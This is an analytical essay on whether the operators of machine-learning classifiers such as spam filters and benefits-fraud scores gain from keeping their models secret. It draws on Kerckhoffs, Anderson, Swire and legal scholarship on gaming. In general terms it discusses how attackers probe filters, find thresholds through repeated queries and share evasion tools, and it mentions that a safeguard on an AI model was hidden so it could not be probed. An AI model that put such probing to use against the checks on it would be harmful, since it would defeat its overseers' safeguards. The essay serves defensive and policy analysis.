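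Kerckhoffs's principle is hard to apply to a spam filter. Kerckhoffs could ask for an open method because he believed, correctly, that someone could design a cipher that would stay secure in practice even if the enemy knew how it worked. Nobody has built a spam filter like that. A spammer who knows exactly how a filter scores messages can keep rewriting an advert until it passes.

### Secrecy as an added cost

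The argument for secrecy starts from the idea that no defence is perfect. Apruzzese and colleagues write that the purpose of security is to make attackers work harder or lose more when they fail. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks that building a tool to produce many varied attacks with no obvious marks in common takes more resources than working out how to fool a model. If most attackers rely on simple tricks, as the study of phishing pages suggests, a small extra burden may be enough to lead some of them to choose other targets.

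The alternative to secrecy is a robust model, one that is hard to fool even for someone who knows it well. Raff and colleagues calculate when such a model is worth using. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of normal inputs, 1% of all inputs are attacks, and every attack succeeds. If a successful attack does no more harm than any other mistake, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Below that, its extra mistakes on normal inputs outweigh the attacks it stops. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, about 86% accuracy is enough.

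Robust models often lose more accuracy than the first figure allows, and they can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies to change the system around the model instead of building a robust one. Such changes don't necessarily involve hiding anything, but the lost accuracy and extra computing do explain why an operator would look for a less demanding alternative to robustness.

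Attackers can share what they learn, which weakens the argument that secrecy helps by making attacks harder. Kerckhoffs answered an early version of this argument. Some of his contemporaries argued that a cipher was good enough if it took three or four hours to break, since orders in a battle are usually out of date by then. He replied that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key.

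If it costs $5,000 to work out how a filter operates, and a spam campaign that gets past it earns $200, no spammer would pay that for one campaign. But somebody could do the work once, build it into a tool and sell copies to 100 spammers for $60 each, making a profit of $1,000. People already trade phishing kits in much this way. An operator therefore has to compare the cost of uncovering its secrets with what everyone who might use them could earn together, not with what a typical attacker earns.

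### Anderson's equivalence argument

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under certain ideal conditions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. Both sides of the debate over secrecy tend to assume that openness helps one more than the other.

His proof uses a standard model of how software improves with testing. Testers find the obvious flaws first, so each new one takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and repair, the rate at which new failures appear is roughly K/t, where K depends on the quality of the original code. If K is 1 and testers with access to the code have spent 10,000 hours looking for flaws, an attacker with the same access can expect to search for about 10,000 hours to find one.

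Now suppose that the company hides the code, which makes every flaw five times harder to find. The testers' 10,000 hours are worth only 2,000, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker who could read the code would find one in about 2,000 hours. But the attacker can't read it either, so the search takes five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again. In general, if hiding the code makes flaws λ times harder to find, the failure rate that an attacker sees is

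K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t.

The two λs cancel only if testers and attackers face the same obstacle. Anderson had in mind mass-market software, where tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the few dozen employees who can read the code. Gmail's spam filter is different because Google's staff can see the whole system and spammers can't. If the staff do all 10,000 hours of testing with full access, an attacker who takes five times as long without that access needs 50,000 hours to find a flaw. Opening the filter would then improve its security only if outsiders contributed more than 40,000 hours of testing.

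Outsiders might not contribute enough hours to finding flaws. Google published Magika, its file-type model, but Google's own researchers reported the attack on it. If hiding the system made flaws only three times harder to find, the bottom of the range that Anderson cites for mature software, outsiders would need to contribute fewer hours, 20,000.

Anderson also assumes that a system has enough flaws for averages to be meaningful, that the flaws are independent, that people find them at random, and that somebody repairs each one as soon as it is found. A machine-learning model has enough flaws, but the other assumptions fit it badly. Attackers who can estimate gradients don't search at random. One successful attack often shows how to make others, as it did with the banks' processors. When a model misreads an altered image, there is no single faulty line of code for a programmer to correct,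 and retraining the model on that image may leave many similar mistakes.

Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find by chance. Together, the flaws cause a failure about once every 1,000 hours, so an attacker needs to search for about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw that the attacker uses.

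If a spam filter's blind spots are like this, outsiders who report them one at a time will hardly improve it. They would do more good by finding a fault that affects many inputs, such as a preprocessing bug or the misclassification of mail from a group of honest senders. Openness may therefore help auditors even when it does little to stop spam.

### Pits, cameras and repeated attacks

Soldiers hide their defences, while many programmers insist that there is no security through obscurity. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, tried to explain why both could be right. He used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but afterwards that trespasser and any companions know where it is. An intruder can, however, walk past a hidden camera many times without discovering it.

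The owner can also dig more pits or move them between attacks, so that each attack is like the first. An operator does roughly the same when it changes its filter. Moving the pits works only if attackers can't predict the change and take longer to find the new pits than the owner takes to dig them.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a model that Swire published in fuller form in 2004. The model sorts cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

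| | Little help to defenders | A lot of help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| A lot of help to attackers | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

Disclosure helps defenders most when many separate people have to protect themselves and nobody can warn them without also warning the attackers, as with software that runs on millions of computers. An army doesn't have this problem because it knows who its soldiers are and can order them to change a defence. In this respect, Gmail's filter is more like an army than like ordinary software, because Google can change it for everyone without telling the public.

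But Gmail's attackers can try again as often as they like, while an army's attackers usually can't. In 2004, on a security mailing list, the programmer Dave Aitel objected to Swire that anyone can attack a program repeatedly by running a copy. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004) includes Swire's answer that this isn't possible if the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access to it. Aitel's point applies to the phishing model that Google put on every Chrome user's computer, and Swire's applies to a model that stays on a company's servers. Moving a model from users' devices to a server therefore makes it easier to keep secret, but only if the company also limits queries.

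Swire's model also has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004). A visible block resembles the pit, and a silent intervention resembles the camera. Anthropic made much the same point when it said it had hidden its first safeguard on Fable because people can probe a visible one. Unlike a camera that films the wrong person, however, a silent restriction on the wrong person does immediate harm.

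### Keeping people guessing

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer model a form of secrecy in which people know there are several possible rules but not which one will apply to them. An employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, and the worker knows which is easier for him. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker can concentrate on the easier one, but if he doesn't know which will count more, he has a reason to work on both.

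A student revising for an exam has a similar choice. She has ten hours, and each hour earns her 10 marks on an easy chapter or 8 on a hard one. If her grade is the average of the two chapters, she should spend all her time on the easy one, which gives her 50, because splitting her time equally gives her only 45. Now suppose the teacher will toss a coin to choose which chapter to test. Revising only the easy chapter still gives her 50 on average, but she gets either 100 or nothing. If she splits her time equally, she gets 50 or 40. With a pass mark of 40, she can be certain of passing only if she studies both.

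The coin works because the student is afraid of failing. If she cared only about her average grade, she would still ignore the hard chapter. Ederer and colleagues found that keeping the rule uncertain is more likely to be worthwhile when workers strongly dislike risk, when they only slightly prefer one task to the other, and when the employer badly needs both tasks done. The drawback is that workers face more risk for the same total effort.

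This suggests that uncertainty will influence an honest loan applicant more than a professional fraudster. The applicant gets one decision and needs it to go her way, so she may try to satisfy every rule she can think of. A fraudster who files 1,000 false applications cares mainly about the average result, because lucky and unlucky outcomes largely even out.

The secrecy in this model is also easy to maintain. The teacher can explain the whole procedure because the only secret is how the coin will land. Like a cryptographic key, that secret can be replaced, here by tossing the coin again.

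### The legal argument about gaming

Legal scholars have argued about how often disclosure leads to gaming, which means changing what a system measures without changing the quality it is meant to assess. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe a contest in which people learn what a system rewards and change their behaviour, and the operator then changes or hides its rules. Laws that require or forbid disclosure influence this contest, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom. For instance, publishing a lender's rule might help applicants who can pay for advice more than those who can't.

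In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg respond to the general claim that secrecy prevents gaming. They argue that people can game a system in far fewer situations than operators suggest, even after substantial disclosure. The risk of gaming depends on how closely the measured features are tied to what the operator cares about, how easily people can alter those features, and whether the alterations lead to wrong decisions.

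Suppose a lender scores applicants on late payments, age and number of credit cards. An applicant who learns that late payments count against her may start paying on time, but that makes her a better borrower, so the lender loses nothing. She can't change her age. She can open more credit cards without being more likely to repay, so the lender has good reason to hide only that part of the rule. Hiding the rest can also harm applicants. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation, borrowers lost loans they deserved because they had to guess the rule.

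Cofone and Strandburg seem to have the better argument where people apply on their own behalf. Their argument is weaker against gangs using stolen identities, as in the British benefits case. An operator that cites gaming to justify secrecy should therefore have to say who would game the system and which feature they would change.

There are also reasons to doubt an operator's own case for secrecy. Swire argues that companies with monopoly power, and public agencies, which face no competition, tend to hide more than is good for society. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which summarises a later article of his, distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy for competitive advantage. A company can easily claim that it is keeping something secret for security when the purpose is to hold back competitors.

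### A spam filter and a benefits-fraud score

These arguments lead to different conclusions for a large email provider's spam filter and a government department's score for possible benefit fraud. The entries in the table are typical of such systems and don't describe a particular one.

| | Spam filter | Benefits-fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | Almost nothing | A false claim, which is a crime, and often a stolen identity |
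| Speed of feedback | Seconds, in an inbox the spammer controls | Weeks or months, often with no clear reason |
| Time to change the defence | Hours or days | Months or longer |
| Who bears the errors | Senders, and recipients who can check the spam folder | Claimants, who may go without money they need |

Secrecy doesn't last long for the spam filter. If a spammer can test 1,000 messages a day and the provider changes its filter daily, the spammer gets 1,000 answers about each version, which is plenty for finding a threshold. The provider protects itself mainly by acting quickly on the constant spam reports from its users. It still has a good reason to hide the model's weights, since spammers who had them could test messages on their own computers, where the provider can't see or limit the attempts.

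The provider has much less reason to hide its mistakes. Telling the shop from the first section that its newsletter had gone to spam would reveal little that a spammer couldn't learn by opening an account and sending it a message. The same applies to publishing how often the filter wrongly blocks legitimate mail.

A lone benefit fraudster learns much more slowly. If each claim takes six weeks, he gets eight or nine answers a year. He would need about ten to find one threshold to within a thousandth of its range by repeated halving. By Swire's reasoning, secrecy should work well here. However, some payments, such as advances, arrive much faster, and a gang with 200 stolen identities could get 200 answers in the same six weeks. The department might not change its model for months. So secrecy works best against lone amateurs, who already risk prosecution, and less well against organised fraud,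 which officials usually give as the reason for secrecy.

The score's mistakes are also far more serious than the filter's. People can retrieve a wrongly filtered email from their spam folder, but a wrongly flagged claimant has no such easy way to recover her payment. If the department rarely changes its model, the same fault may keep harming people like her for years. She is also the person most likely to notice the fault, if somebody tells her the score played a part.

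The department can reduce this harm and keep most of the security. It could hide the threshold and any indicators that a gang could easily fake, while letting an independent reviewer see everything. It has no good reason to hide that the score exists. Someone who knows that the department compares claims with bank records may decide not to lie, and Swire lists deterrence among the reasons for disclosure.

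The department could also check some claims at random. If it picked 2% of them, a gang that made 200 false claims could expect four checks, and would have about a 98% chance of at least one, even if it knew how the department chose. Some honest claimants would be checked too, but their age or nationality wouldn't make a check more likely. The results would also show how much fraud the score misses and which groups it wrongly flags. Only the random draw would have to stay secret, and the department could replace it every day.
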